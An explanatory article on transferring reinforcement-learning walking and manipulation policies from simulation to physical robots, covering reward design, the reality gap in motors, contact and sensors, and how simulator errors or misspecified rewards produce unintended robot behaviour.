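# Sim-to-real transfer of reinforcement learning policies and unexpected behaviour in physical robots

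## How is a robot trained in simulation, and what is the sim-to-real gap?

Sim-to-real transfer means taking a controller that learned its task in a computer simulation and running it on a physical robot. The controller is a *policy*, a function that turns sensor readings into commands for the robot's joints, and is usually a neural network. Engineers train it through trial and error, using reinforcement learning, instead of programming its movements by hand. At every time step, a program computes a reward, a number that rates how well the robot is doing, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to collect as much reward as possible. Many walking robots learn to walk this way. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists robot arms that assemble parts and small drones that beat human champions at racing.

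A simulation only approximates the real robot, so a policy that walks well in simulation may stagger, shake or fall on a real floor. Other odd behaviour comes from the reward and appears in the simulator too. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each part of the training does.

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) reduces the process of training a robot in simulation to four steps: build a simulated robot and its surroundings, write a reward for the behaviour you want, train a policy, and run it on the physical robot. The Booster T1, a small humanoid with 23 joints, is a convenient example because Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Booster Gym*, published the code and most of the settings they used to teach it to walk.

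### From sensor readings to torque

The T1's policy runs 50 times a second, and each time it receives 47 numbers. Thirty of them are proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body: twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds, three numbers for the rotation of the trunk and three for the direction of gravity. Three more carry the joystick command (forward speed, sideways speed and turning speed), two give the position in a regular stepping cycle, and the last twelve are the policy's previous output. The policy receives no camera images and no measurement of how fast the robot is travelling. A humanoid cannot measure that speed on board without a well-calibrated estimator (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026, *STRIDE*).

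The policy's output is twelve numbers, one for each joint it controls. These are not torques. Each is an offset $a$ from a default joint angle $q_0$, which gives a target angle $q_{\text{des}} = q_0 + a$. A joint controller, a faster loop in the motor's own electronics, then turns the target into torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's measured angle and $\dot q$ is its measured speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with stiffness $k_p$. The second resists motion, with damping $k_d$. Bohlinger and Peters simulate the T1 with two settings of these gains. Suppose a knee is 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 0.5 radian per second. With one setting, a stiffness of 60 and a damping of 3, the torque is 60 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 newton-metres. With the other, a stiffness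 of 25 and a damping of 0.6, the same policy output produces 2.2 newton-metres, about half as much.

The formula also means that a knee under load never reaches its target. To hold 6 newton-metres at a standstill, the target must lie 0.1 radian beyond the actual angle with a stiffness of 60, and 0.24 radian beyond it with a stiffness of 25. The policy learns these overshoots, so its outputs work only with gains close to those used in training. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the joint controller's settings on the robot in line with the simulation. They chose target angles because the fast inner loop makes the real robot steadier than it would be with a policy that outputs torque directly. But Zakka and colleagues trained a policy that outputs torques 200 times a second for a robot arm that turns a foam block, and it also worked on the hardware.

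In training, the torque acts on a simulated body. *Booster Lab* (2026), a later training pipeline for the T1, divides time into slices of 0.005 seconds, with four slices to each policy step. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes what most simulators do in each slice: they find which bodies touch or are about to touch, work out the contact forces, and move everything forward. The details vary between physics engines. According to its manual, *Numerical Methods Primer*, the DART engine computes accelerations from the forces, uses them to update the velocities, corrects the velocities for contacts, and only then updates the positions. Without the correction, a foot half a millimetre above the floor and descending at 0.2 metres per second would be half a millimetre inside the floor one slice later. The engine therefore applies an impulse that stops the descent, and friction limits how far the foot may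 slide. A real foot and a real floor deform a little instead, and much of what can go wrong later starts in this contact calculation.

After the last slice, *mjlab*, a current open-source training framework (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), checks whether the episode should end, computes the reward, resets any robot that has fallen, draws a new command if one is due, sometimes pushes the robot, and assembles the next set of observations. Then the policy runs again.

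### What the reward adds up to

The reward that Wang and colleagues use is a weighted sum of 22 terms. A cut-down version with three of them shows how such a sum works:

$$r = e^{-(v^{*}-v)^2/0.25} \;-\; 5\,\lVert g_{xy}\rVert^2 \;-\; \lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The first term gives a reward of up to 1 for moving at the commanded speed $v^{*}$. The second penalises leaning, where $g_{xy}$ is the part of the gravity direction that does not point straight down through the trunk. The third penalises abrupt changes in the joint targets. The weights come from *Booster Gym*, and the width of 0.25 comes from a reward for a four-legged robot in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021).

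Suppose the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second. A robot that walks at 0.4, leans by 0.1 radian and shifts each of its twelve targets by 0.05 radian per step receives a reward of about 0.96 − 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.88. One that stands still receives 0.37, because the speed term remains above zero even when the speed is off by that much. The simulator has to supply the true speed $v$ for this calculation, because the robot itself cannot read it. No reward is computed once the policy runs on hardware.

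An episode in *Booster Gym* lasts at most 1,500 policy steps, or 30 seconds. It ends early if the trunk drops too low or moves too fast, and from then on the robot earns nothing. The training algorithm does not maximize the plain sum, however. It multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. That changes which behaviour pays:

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Plain sum over 30 s | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
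|---|---|---|---|
| Walks for the whole episode | 0.88 | 1,321 | 88 |
| Stands still for the whole episode | 0.37 | 552 | 37 |
| Walks, then falls after 5 s | 0.88 until the fall | 220 | 81 |

When rewards are simply added up, standing still scores higher than walking for five seconds and falling over, but with the discount, any walk longer than about 1.1 seconds scores higher than standing. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that an even shorter horizon helped with simple walking tasks. With their discount factor of 0.97, a reward one second ahead counts for only about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

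Designers have to handle the end of an episode carefully. Reaching the 30-second limit is not a failure, so the algorithm credits the robot with an estimate of the reward it would have earned if the episode had continued. Wang and colleagues also never let the total reward for a step fall below zero. Without that floor, a robot stuck at a lean of 30 degrees in the example above would receive about −0.9 at every step, and the quickest way to improve its score would be to fall and end the episode.

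Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that improves the policy, also trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. When a varied action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one round. The critic receives 13 additional inputs that are available only in the simulator, including the robot's exact mass, its true speed and the force of any push.

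Wang and colleagues copy only the policy onto the robot, compiled into a file that the T1's onboard processor evaluates in less than a millisecond. They don't change the policy afterwards, so the transfer is *zero-shot*, meaning that no further training takes place on the hardware. The robot can react to a stumble because its sensor readings change, but the stumble doesn't change the network. In demonstrations, their T1 walked on grass, soil and a 10-degree slope, and regained its balance within a few steps after a 10-kilogram ball struck it. They don't report the number of trials or falls.

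### Why the training happens in a simulator

The obvious alternative to simulation is to train the real robot, but this can be slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) gives an early example of a small two-wheeled robot that took 65 hours of real time to learn to drive around without collisions. Jakobi adds that any training on real hardware has to deal with limited battery life, breakdowns from constant wear, and the need for the robot to return to the start of each trial without a person carrying it.

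Falling is the main problem when training a humanoid on real hardware. Bohlinger and Peters counted falls while a single simulated robot learned to walk over 83 minutes of experience. With their most efficient method, the T1 and another small humanoid, the Unitree G1, each fell about 440 times. With softer joints, and without a trick that mirrors each experience from left to right, the average was over 2,000 falls, and in half of the runs the robot never learned to walk. On a real robot, each fall would require a reset and cause some wear. Four-legged robots are more stable, and several groups have taught them to walk directly on hardware within minutes, so the risk of damage is a stronger reason to use simulation for two-legged robots.

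A simulator can also run many robots at once. Rudin and colleagues made this routine by running the physics, the reward and the learning on one graphics card, where they trained 4,096 simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal in parallel. Each copy ran for 24 time steps, the algorithm updated the shared policy, and the cycle repeated 1,500 times. This produced about 147 million time steps of a fiftieth of a second each, equivalent to about 34 days of continuous walking. Training took under 20 minutes, compared with 12 to 120 hours for earlier rough-terrain controllers. Training on flat ground took less than four minutes. The policy then climbed stairs on the real ANYmal, although the team capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second because of errors in the robot's map of the ground.

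Training for humanoids has since become comparably fast. In 2025 Zakka and colleagues trained walking policies for the G1 and T1 robots in under 30 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, and Seo and colleagues needed 15 minutes on one card, with fewer than ten reward terms. Both teams ran their policies on the physical robots. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) reach a set standard of walking on rough ground in 0.77 minutes with four data-centre cards. This time excludes program start-up and compilation, and they have so far tested the result only in simulation.

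Speed matters because engineers may have to train a policy more than once. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers run a policy on the robot, discover something the simulation got wrong, correct the simulator, and train again. It is normal for a first transfer to go badly.

### Two gaps under one name

People call the whole problem the "sim-to-real gap". Aljalbout and colleagues split it in two, and the distinction is worth keeping. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real robot and surroundings. It has a part for dynamics and a part for perception:

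$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

For a state $s$ and a command $a$ that occur in the real environment $\mathcal{M}_r$, $T_{\text{real}}$ gives the probabilities of what happens next on the robot, and $T_{\text{sim}}$ gives them for the simulator started from the same state. $D$ is some measure of how far apart the two are, and the gap is the average of $D$ over real states and commands. The second formula does the same for the sensor readings $O$ that a state produces.

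The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy $\pi$. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the discounted reward that the policy collects on average in environment $\mathcal{M}$, then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\big|$$

with $\mathcal{M}_s$ for the simulation and $\mathcal{M}_r$ for reality.

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. For example, a simulated cart might move at a speed equal to the effort its policy outputs, while the real cart's weak motor delivers only 70 percent of that speed. If the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second, a policy that always outputs 0.5 drives the real cart at 0.35. A second policy starts with the same output but has a speed sensor, and at each step it adds half of the remaining shortfall to its output. On the real cart, the shortfall starts at 0.15 and shrinks by 35 percent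 per step, reaching 0.002 after ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Feedback has removed nearly all of the second policy's performance gap, although the reality gap is the same for both policies.

The reward also tolerates some error. Under the speed term used above, even the first policy earns 0.91 per step instead of 1, because the term is nearly flat around its peak. Jakobi compares this to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where being off by a metre or so makes no difference. Errors in parts of the simulation that a policy never relies on, such as the sliding friction for a robot that never slips, don't matter either.

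Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, and they define the aim of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap, $G_{\text{perf}}$. A policy that makes the robot fall immediately in both simulation and reality would meet that aim as written, so a small gap indicates a good policy only if the policy also does well in simulation.

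### The Khepera experiments

The idea of a reality gap predates these walking robots. It comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that bred robot controllers by artificial selection. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs which worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested a version of that claim in their 1995 paper *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

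Their robot was the Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and built a simulation that ran in steps of a tenth of a second. They started with 64 random neural networks in the simulation and let the better ones reproduce with small mutations. This continued for 1,000 evaluations, each consisting of two 20-second trials. One task was to drive fast and straight among four cardboard cylinders in a small arena, and the other was to find a desk lamp.

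The experiment compared three levels of noise, meaning random error added to the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. Each combination of task and noise level was run five times, for thirty runs in all. The researchers then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and gave two marks out of ten, one for the quality of the behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot matched it.

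| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise scored best in every column. These results alone are weak evidence, because the experimenters scored their own robots by eye, each cell had five runs, and the scores overlapped. Two of the failures are stronger evidence because the mechanism behind each is clear.

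In a simulator with no noise, one network learned to circle the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, and it scored well however long the simulation ran. The real Khepera robot turned through a slightly different angle each time, so it drifted off the circuit, and it ran into things because the network didn't use the sensors on one side.

Too much simulated noise caused a less obvious problem. One lamp-seeking network steered with two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot directly faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive it forward. In the simulator, the doubled noise repeatedly pushed both readings over the threshold at once, so the robot advanced. The real Khepera lacked this extra noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed away from it into the rear wall.

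Both networks had come to depend on an error in the simulator, a zero in one case and a factor of two in the other. Jakobi and colleagues thought the Khepera was far easier to simulate than most robots, and expected the approach to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex. Two years later Jakobi proposed a way around that. He reasoned that a controller can only exploit what stays the same from trial to trial, so the designer should model a few essential things well and vary everything else at random. This was a forerunner of what roboticists now call domain randomization. Using deliberately crude simulations, he evolved one controller that gave a real Khepera a simple memory and another that steered a camera-carrying robot towards a triangle rather than a square.

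## Where do the simulator and the real robot differ?

A command passes through several stages between the policy and the robot's motion, and sensors then measure the result. The simulator simplifies each stage, and a modelling error in any of them can change what the robot does. Aljalbout and colleagues list many differences between simulators and real robots, with a typical symptom for each, but mostly without measurements.

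### Delay

In a basic simulation, a command takes effect the moment the policy computes it. On a real robot, time passes while the sensors take readings, the software estimates the robot's state, the policy runs, messages travel to the motors, and the motors respond. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds these five delays to get the total. The sum is correct only if the steps run one after another. If they overlap, the relevant delay is the age of a sensor reading when the motor acts on it.

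The harm depends on how fast the robot is moving. One full cycle of a repeated motion is 360 degrees, so a delay of $d$ seconds puts a motion of $f$ cycles per second behind by

$$\varphi = 360^\circ \times f \times d$$

For a leg that swings five times a second, a delay of 20 milliseconds causes a phase lag of 360 × 5 × 0.02 = 36 degrees, or a tenth of a cycle. If the swing follows a sine curve, the leg's position is off by up to 62 percent of the swing's amplitude. At one swing per second, the same delay causes a lag of 7 degrees and an error of up to 13 percent. Twenty milliseconds is one step of a policy that runs 50 times a second, so a single late message can cause this much lag. Delay can also make the robot shake visibly, because the policy's corrections arrive late and can push a joint in the direction it is already moving.

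Some delays are too short to matter much. The electronics that drive a motor add a few hundred microseconds, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. At five cycles per second, a delay of 300 microseconds causes only half a degree of phase lag. Lost messages are harder to deal with. After a long gap in communication, many robots run a fallback routine that overrides the policy and slows the robot to a safe stop. The robot may freeze or move jerkily, and the policy hasn't been trained with this routine because simulators almost never include it.

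### The joint controller, the motor and the gears

A simulated joint controller usually contains little more than a stiffness and damping formula. The firmware in a real motor may also smooth the command, limit how fast it can change, and suppress vibration at certain frequencies. Manufacturers often restrict access to this code, so engineers may not know what it does.

Even a mild filter in the firmware can delay a robot's movements. For example, a simple low-pass filter, which weakens fast signals, might have a cutoff of 20 cycles per second. A leg motion at five cycles per second would then lose only 3 percent of its size but lag by 14 degrees, the same lag that 8 milliseconds of extra delay would cause. An engineer who checks only how far the leg swings would miss the lag.

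In most simulators, motors produce torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. In a real motor, the current takes time to build up, and the gears add friction and backlash, which is free play between the teeth. When the joint reverses, the motor has to turn through this play before the leg or arm moves. The electronics can also set the motor's voltage only in small steps, which leaves a dead zone around zero. Small, slow movements are affected most and may turn into jitter or not happen at all.

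Friction, like a load, can hold a joint short of its target. With a stiffness of 25, a joint that takes 1.5 newton-metres to get moving can stop 3.4 degrees short. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, compared simulated and real joint angles for a UR7e, an industrial robot arm, on a test motion. The angles differed by about 7 degrees (root mean square) when friction, motor delay and the inertia of the spinning motor parts were all left at zero in the simulator. Using measured values reduced the difference to under 2 degrees.

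Gears also change how heavy a joint feels to its motor. If the motor turns $N$ times for each turn of the joint, the inertia of its rotor counts $N^2$ times at the joint. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, used a motor unit with a ratio of 99 to 1, which multiplies the rotor's inertia by 9,801. They express the mismatch between a simulated and a real joint in one formula:

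$$\Delta P(s) = \frac{I_{\text{sim}}\,s + D}{J_{\text{real}}\,s + d_{\text{real}}} - 1$$

Here $I_{\text{sim}}$ and $D$ are the inertia and damping in the simulation, and $J_{\text{real}}$ and $d_{\text{real}}$ are those of the real motor and gears. For motion at $f$ cycles per second, $s$ equals $2\pi f i$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit. If the two joints match, $\Delta P$ is zero. The size of $1 + \Delta P$ is how far the real joint moves divided by how far the simulated one moves under the same oscillating torque.

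For the 99-to-1 unit, Yamamori and colleagues list a real inertia of 0.0152 kg·m² and a real damping of 1.0 N·m·s/rad, while their simulation uses 0.1 and 3.46. $\Delta P$ is 3.46 / 1.0 − 1 = 2.46 for very slow motion, where the inertia terms are negligible, and 0.1 / 0.0152 − 1 = 5.6 for very fast motion, where the damping terms are negligible. At five cycles per second, $s$ is 31.4$i$ and the fraction becomes (3.46 + 3.14$i$) / (1.0 + 0.48$i$), whose magnitude is 4.2. The real joint would swing about four times as far as the simulated one and lead it in phase by about 17 degrees.

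These figures exaggerate the errors of a careful simulation. Yamamori and colleagues chose the simulated values to describe a convenient ideal joint, and then made the motor's controller imitate it. The simulated joint controller supplies the damping $D$, whereas $d_{\text{real}}$ comes only from the motor and gears. If the real controller also supplied damping of 3.46, the fraction for slow motion would fall from 3.46 to 0.78, although the inertia would still be wrong. The formula is more useful for finding which error matters at which speed. In the motor unit that the team used for a humanoid, the real inertia is larger than the simulated one, 0.0763 against 0.05, so very fast motions would come out a third too small instead of too large. Friction and outside loads act as extra torques and do not appear in the fraction.

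### Battery voltage and bodies that bend

A simulated motor can usually produce the same maximum torque at any time. A real motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops when the motors draw a lot of current and varies with temperature, charge and age. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include these voltage changes because they are so irregular.

A drop in battery voltage takes away a larger share of a motor's maximum torque when the robot moves fast. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, and only the difference between the two drives current. Suppose a 48-volt battery sags to 43 volts. If voltage sets the limit, a motor at standstill loses about 10 percent of its maximum torque. At a speed where the motor generates 36 volts, the difference shrinks from 12 volts to 7, and the motor loses over 40 percent. A robot with a sagging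 battery might therefore stand and walk normally but lack the torque for a jump or a quick recovery step. Aljalbout and colleagues predict this kind of torque shortage, but they don't say how much torque a walking robot loses in practice.

Simulators also treat each part of the robot as rigid. Real frames bend and vibrate under load, and no two robots have quite the same dimensions. Yin and colleagues found that the standard model of the UR7e consistently misplaced the gripper until they replaced it with one built from the factory's calibration of their own arm. If the shoulder angle is off by half a degree, a hand 0.8 metres from the shoulder is off by 7 millimetres. That may not matter when a robot is waving, but *Physical AI* describes an insertion task in which the part had only half a millimetre of clearance. Wear and heat also change the friction and play in the joints, so a simulation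 that matched the new robot can become less accurate.

The physics engine may be unable to represent some of the robot's mechanisms. The gripper that Yin and colleagues used has linked bars that form closed loops, which their engine does not support. When they left the simulated finger joints unconstrained, the gripper became springy, unlike the real one. They instead made the joints copy one another's motion, and judged the remaining error small enough for their tasks.

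### Contact with the ground or an object

The factors described so far determine how a leg or arm moves through the air. When the limb touches something, the forces on it can change within milliseconds, and the simulator has to calculate them from an idealized description of the surfaces.

*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of the methods in use, starts from the physical laws that these calculations are meant to satisfy. The Signorini condition describes the push between two bodies. If $g$ is the gap between them and $f_n$ is the force pushing them apart, then

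$$g \ge 0, \qquad f_n \ge 0, \qquad g\, f_n = 0$$

The bodies cannot overlap or pull on each other, and they push only when the gap is zero. Engineers call this an either-or or *complementarity* condition, because at least one of the two quantities must be zero. Coulomb's law limits the sideways friction force $f_t$:

$$\lVert f_t \rVert \le \mu f_n$$

The friction coefficient $\mu$ depends on the two surfaces. A foot that carries 300 newtons with a coefficient of 0.6 sticks until the sideways force exceeds 180 newtons. It then slides, while friction stays at 180 newtons and opposes the motion. Friction in this direction removes energy as fast as possible, which is the principle of maximum dissipation.

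#### Why exact contact is expensive

Contact is hard to simulate because the simulator must find the forces and the motion together. Whether a foot slips depends on the forces, and the forces depend on whether it slips. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains how the complementarity conditions determine whether each contact separates, sticks or slides, without anyone specifying it in advance. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of contacts. A humanoid standing on the four corners of each foot has eight contact points, and if each can separate, stick or slide, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Solvers don't try every combination, but they must satisfy all the conditions at once, because a force at one corner affects the motion of all the others.

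The friction law makes contact forces harder to compute because the forces it allows form a curved cone, which makes the equations nonlinear. The equations may also have more than one solution. When a rigid foot rests on four corners, the total load and its balance point do not determine how much each corner carries. If you add a newton to two diagonally opposite corners of a rectangular foot and take a newton from the other two, the foot still balances. Beker and colleagues discuss how the solver's method then selects one solution. Two simulators can therefore compute different forces under the same motionless foot without either making an error.

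The simulator also has to be fast. Training 4,096 simulated robots at 200 time steps per second takes about 820,000 of these calculations for each second of simulated time, so the simulator has to use approximations for training to finish in minutes.

#### What simulators do instead

One approximation replaces the curved friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid. This makes the nonlinear problem linear, as *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments through Linear Complementarity* (2026) explains in its review of contact methods. But it also makes friction depend on direction. If a four-sided pyramid fits inside the cone with its edges pointing forwards, backwards, left and right, a foot has full grip in those directions but only 71 percent of it along the diagonals. With eight sides, the foot has at least 92 percent in every direction. A simulated foot may therefore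 slip on a diagonal step where the real one would hold.

Bullet, a widely used physics engine, keeps the complementarity conditions but solves them only approximately, by repeatedly correcting the contacts. If it stops early, some error remains, and bodies may overlap slightly or move when they should be still.

MuJoCo, another common engine, softens the contact conditions. *Physical AI* explains that this makes the problem smoother and gives it a well-defined answer, but lets objects overlap slightly and adds some give to the contact. This is often harmless, and a calibrated soft contact can model a rubber fingertip better than a rigid contact can. But when a part has to fit tightly, the softness can let a simulated part slide into place where the real one would jam.

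The most direct way to soften contact is to put a stiff spring between the two bodies whenever they overlap. If the spring has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a 30-kilogram robot sinks 3 millimetres into the floor. Making the floor ten times stiffer reduces this to 0.3 millimetres, but with a simple stepping method, a one-kilogram foot on that floor then needs time slices shorter than 2 milliseconds, or the calculated bounces grow without limit. The 5-millisecond slices used to train the T1 would be too long. Engines that solve for the contact forces avoid this failure, but greater accuracy still takes more computing time.

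Real impacts are also more complicated than either a rigid or a springy contact. Aljalbout and colleagues note that materials deform under pressure and friction changes with sliding speed. Simulators usually replace detailed shapes with simpler ones and check for contact only at intervals. Yin and colleagues modelled surfaces in detail for their assembly tasks and used time steps of 1/120 of a second. A gripper travelling at 0.1 metres per second moves about 0.8 millimetres in one step, more than the clearance in the insertion task above.

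#### Simulated impacts against measured ones

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compares measured tosses of a cube with the output of three simulators, MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake. Each simulator used the contact settings found to match the real tosses most closely. The errors that remained are shown below with their standard deviations.

| Simulator | Best-fitting friction | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) |
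|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 ± 8.2 | 16.5 ± 20.0 |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 ± 8.9 | 16.5 ± 20.2 |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 ± 10.8 | 21.7 ± 21.4 |

The paper describes all three as accurate. For a cube 10 centimetres wide, the average position error would be between 1.4 and 2.5 centimetres, which is good for a tumbling object but far too large for a robot placing a part in a hole. The spread of the rotation errors is about as large as their average, so many tosses probably matched well while some ended very differently. A small error in how a corner lands can change which way the cube rolls.

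The friction column shows the more troubling result. For the same cube, the best value for Bullet was more than three times the best value for Drake. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the engines define their settings. Even so, a friction coefficient that works in one simulator can't simply be copied into another, because it reflects both the cube and the errors in that simulator's contact model.

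*Contact Models in Robotics* is more critical of the methods themselves. It implemented the main variants in one program and found that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap. The two results are compatible because a cube that nobody is controlling is an easy case, with settings chosen to suit it. A robot has many contacts at once, and its policy responds to each error by moving differently. Yin and colleagues saw this on their arm, where some policies learned in simulation to turn a peg in the gripper by pushing it against the back of the hole. This often failed on the real robot because the contact forces were slightly different.

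### Sensors on the way back

The policy gets its input from the robot's sensors. Many simulators model sensor error by adding random noise to the exact value, with constant strength and independently at each reading. Real errors can persist over many readings and change with temperature and motion.

Averaging sensor readings reduces independent noise but not a constant offset. Suppose each reading of the trunk's tilt has a typical independent error of 1 degree. Over half a second, a policy running at 50 steps per second receives 25 readings, and their average is typically off by only 0.2 degrees. But if the sensor is mounted at a 1-degree angle, all 25 readings are shifted by the same 1 degree, and so is their average. A policy trained only with independent noise can learn to rely on the average, and the robot may then lean or drift steadily to one side.

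Depth cameras, which measure distance, lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, and ordinary cameras blur fast motion. Touch sensors often rely on a soft skin that simulators reproduce only roughly. According to *Physical AI*, a sensing error usually makes the robot carry out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time. If a gripper closes two centimetres beside a cup, it is hard to tell by watching whether the camera or the arm is at fault.

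### Differences outside the physics

Safety limits are a common mismatch that would remain even with a perfect physics engine. Laboratories may use virtual walls to keep a real robot within an area but leave the walls out of the simulation. Yin and colleagues limited the torque only on the real arm, because the limit made learning worse in simulation. They also halved the range of the simulated wrist joints to keep the policy from learning to twist them so far that the real arm would reach a limit and shut down. A policy trained without a safety limit may keep commanding a movement that the limit prevents.

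The joint controller may run at different rates in simulation and on the robot. *Physical AI* gives the example of HoST, a policy that teaches the Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up. The policy updates its targets 50 times a second in both settings, but the joint controller runs 200 times a second in simulation and 500 on the robot. This difference can change how a joint moves even when the gains are identical. For example, suppose a joint has an inertia of 0.0152 kg·m² and a damping gain of 3, and the controller holds each torque until its next update. At 200 updates per second, damping removes 99 percent of the joint's speed between updates. At 500, it removes 39 percent, so the joint slows more gradually. With half the inertia, the slower controller would reverse the joint at almost full speed on each update, while the faster one would still bring it smoothly to rest.

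The simulator and the real robot can also differ in how they compute the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of a point on the robot, and a desired force at that point into joint torques. Yin and colleagues found that simulators may compute it at a link's centre of mass, whereas the controller on the real robot may use another point. If the points are 5 centimetres apart and the arm pushes with 20 newtons at right angles to the line between them, the torque differs by 1 newton-metre. The arm then twists as it pushes, even if every mass, length and friction value in the simulation is correct.

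Finally, the simulator's test for success may differ from what the real task requires. *Physical AI* describes a test that accepts a part once it reaches the right depth, even if the part would not stay there in a real fixture. It also describes SimToolReal, a system for handling tools, which measures how many positions in a demonstrated movement the tool reaches. A robot can move a hammer along the right path without driving the nail in. In such cases, the policy may do exactly what it did in simulation, and a person watching will still call it a failure. Starting positions can also be unrealistic. A simulator can start an episode with an object placed perfectly in the gripper, but nobody does this for the real robot.

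### Which differences matter most?

For legged robots, the evidence suggests that the simulator and the real robot differ mainly in how the motors behave. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots, and that rigid-body models are accurate enough for most walking. To train these policies, teams often varied the simulated physics and used motor models learned from real data. Yamamori and colleagues also call the actuators a major source of the gap between simulation and reality.

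But they also point out that most demonstrations with modelled actuators use motors with low gear ratios, which produce close to the commanded torque. With high ratios, friction and backlash can dominate. Walking robots may therefore owe some of their success to the choice of motors as well as to better simulation. This ranking is also based on what teams needed to succeed, not on an experiment that removed one cause at a time from the same robot. Contact becomes more important for jumps and hard landings, where *Physical AI* warns that a small difference at the foot can change the motion of the whole body.

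Manipulation is harder to transfer because simulated contact, soft objects and camera images all differ from reality, and teams typically need some real data. Sources disagree on how much the images matter. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues in which a robot used camera images to push an object across a table. Improving the simulator's physics helped more than making its images more realistic, and a modest visual difference between simulation and reality was even useful. Aljalbout and colleagues put more weight on vision. They list photorealistic rendering among the remaining challenges, and prefer depth measurements to colour images because depth differs less between simulation and reality. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Wei and colleagues trained their policy on both simulated and real images, whereas a policy trained only in simulation receives no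 real images until it runs on the robot.

Yin and colleagues found that the differences between the simulator and the real robot depend heavily on the task, even with one robot and one training method. They trained policies to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer, then ran them on the real arm from camera images, without any training on that arm.

| Task | Success in simulation, from images | Success on the real arm, from images |
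|---|---|---|
| Peg | 55% | 85% |
| Table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Drawer | 84% | 15% |

The exact percentages for the real arm are consistent with 41, 55 and 52 trials. Two of the policies did better on hardware than in simulation, possibly because the simulated tests included harder conditions, such as more varied lighting and starting positions. The drawer policy's success rate fell by more than half. Unrealistic images were probably not the main problem, because the peg policy did so well with the same cameras. Yin and colleagues blame small errors in controlling the arm, since the policy has to flip the drawer over before pushing it in. The remaining joint error of up to 2 degrees was too large for the flip, although the peg policy could tolerate it.

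## How does training in simulation produce behaviour nobody asked for?

Training favours whatever behaviour gets the most reward in the simulator, which can produce unwanted behaviour in two ways. In *simulator exploitation*, the policy gains reward from an error in the simulated physics. The term describes the result of training and doesn't imply that the policy intends anything. The behaviour usually fails on the robot because the real world doesn't contain the error. In *reward misspecification*, the reward function rewards behaviour its designers did not want. This can happen even when the simulated physics is accurate, so the behaviour can also work on the robot, and a better simulator will not remove it.

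The performance gap helps engineers distinguish a policy that exploits simulator errors from one trained with a bad reward function. The first has a high return in simulation and a low one on the robot, while the second can have a high return in both even though people watching think the robot walks badly. In principle, engineers can also run the policy under corrected physics and recompute the return with the same reward function. If the return falls sharply, the policy depended on the simulator error. If it stays high and the odd behaviour continues, the reward function needs changing.

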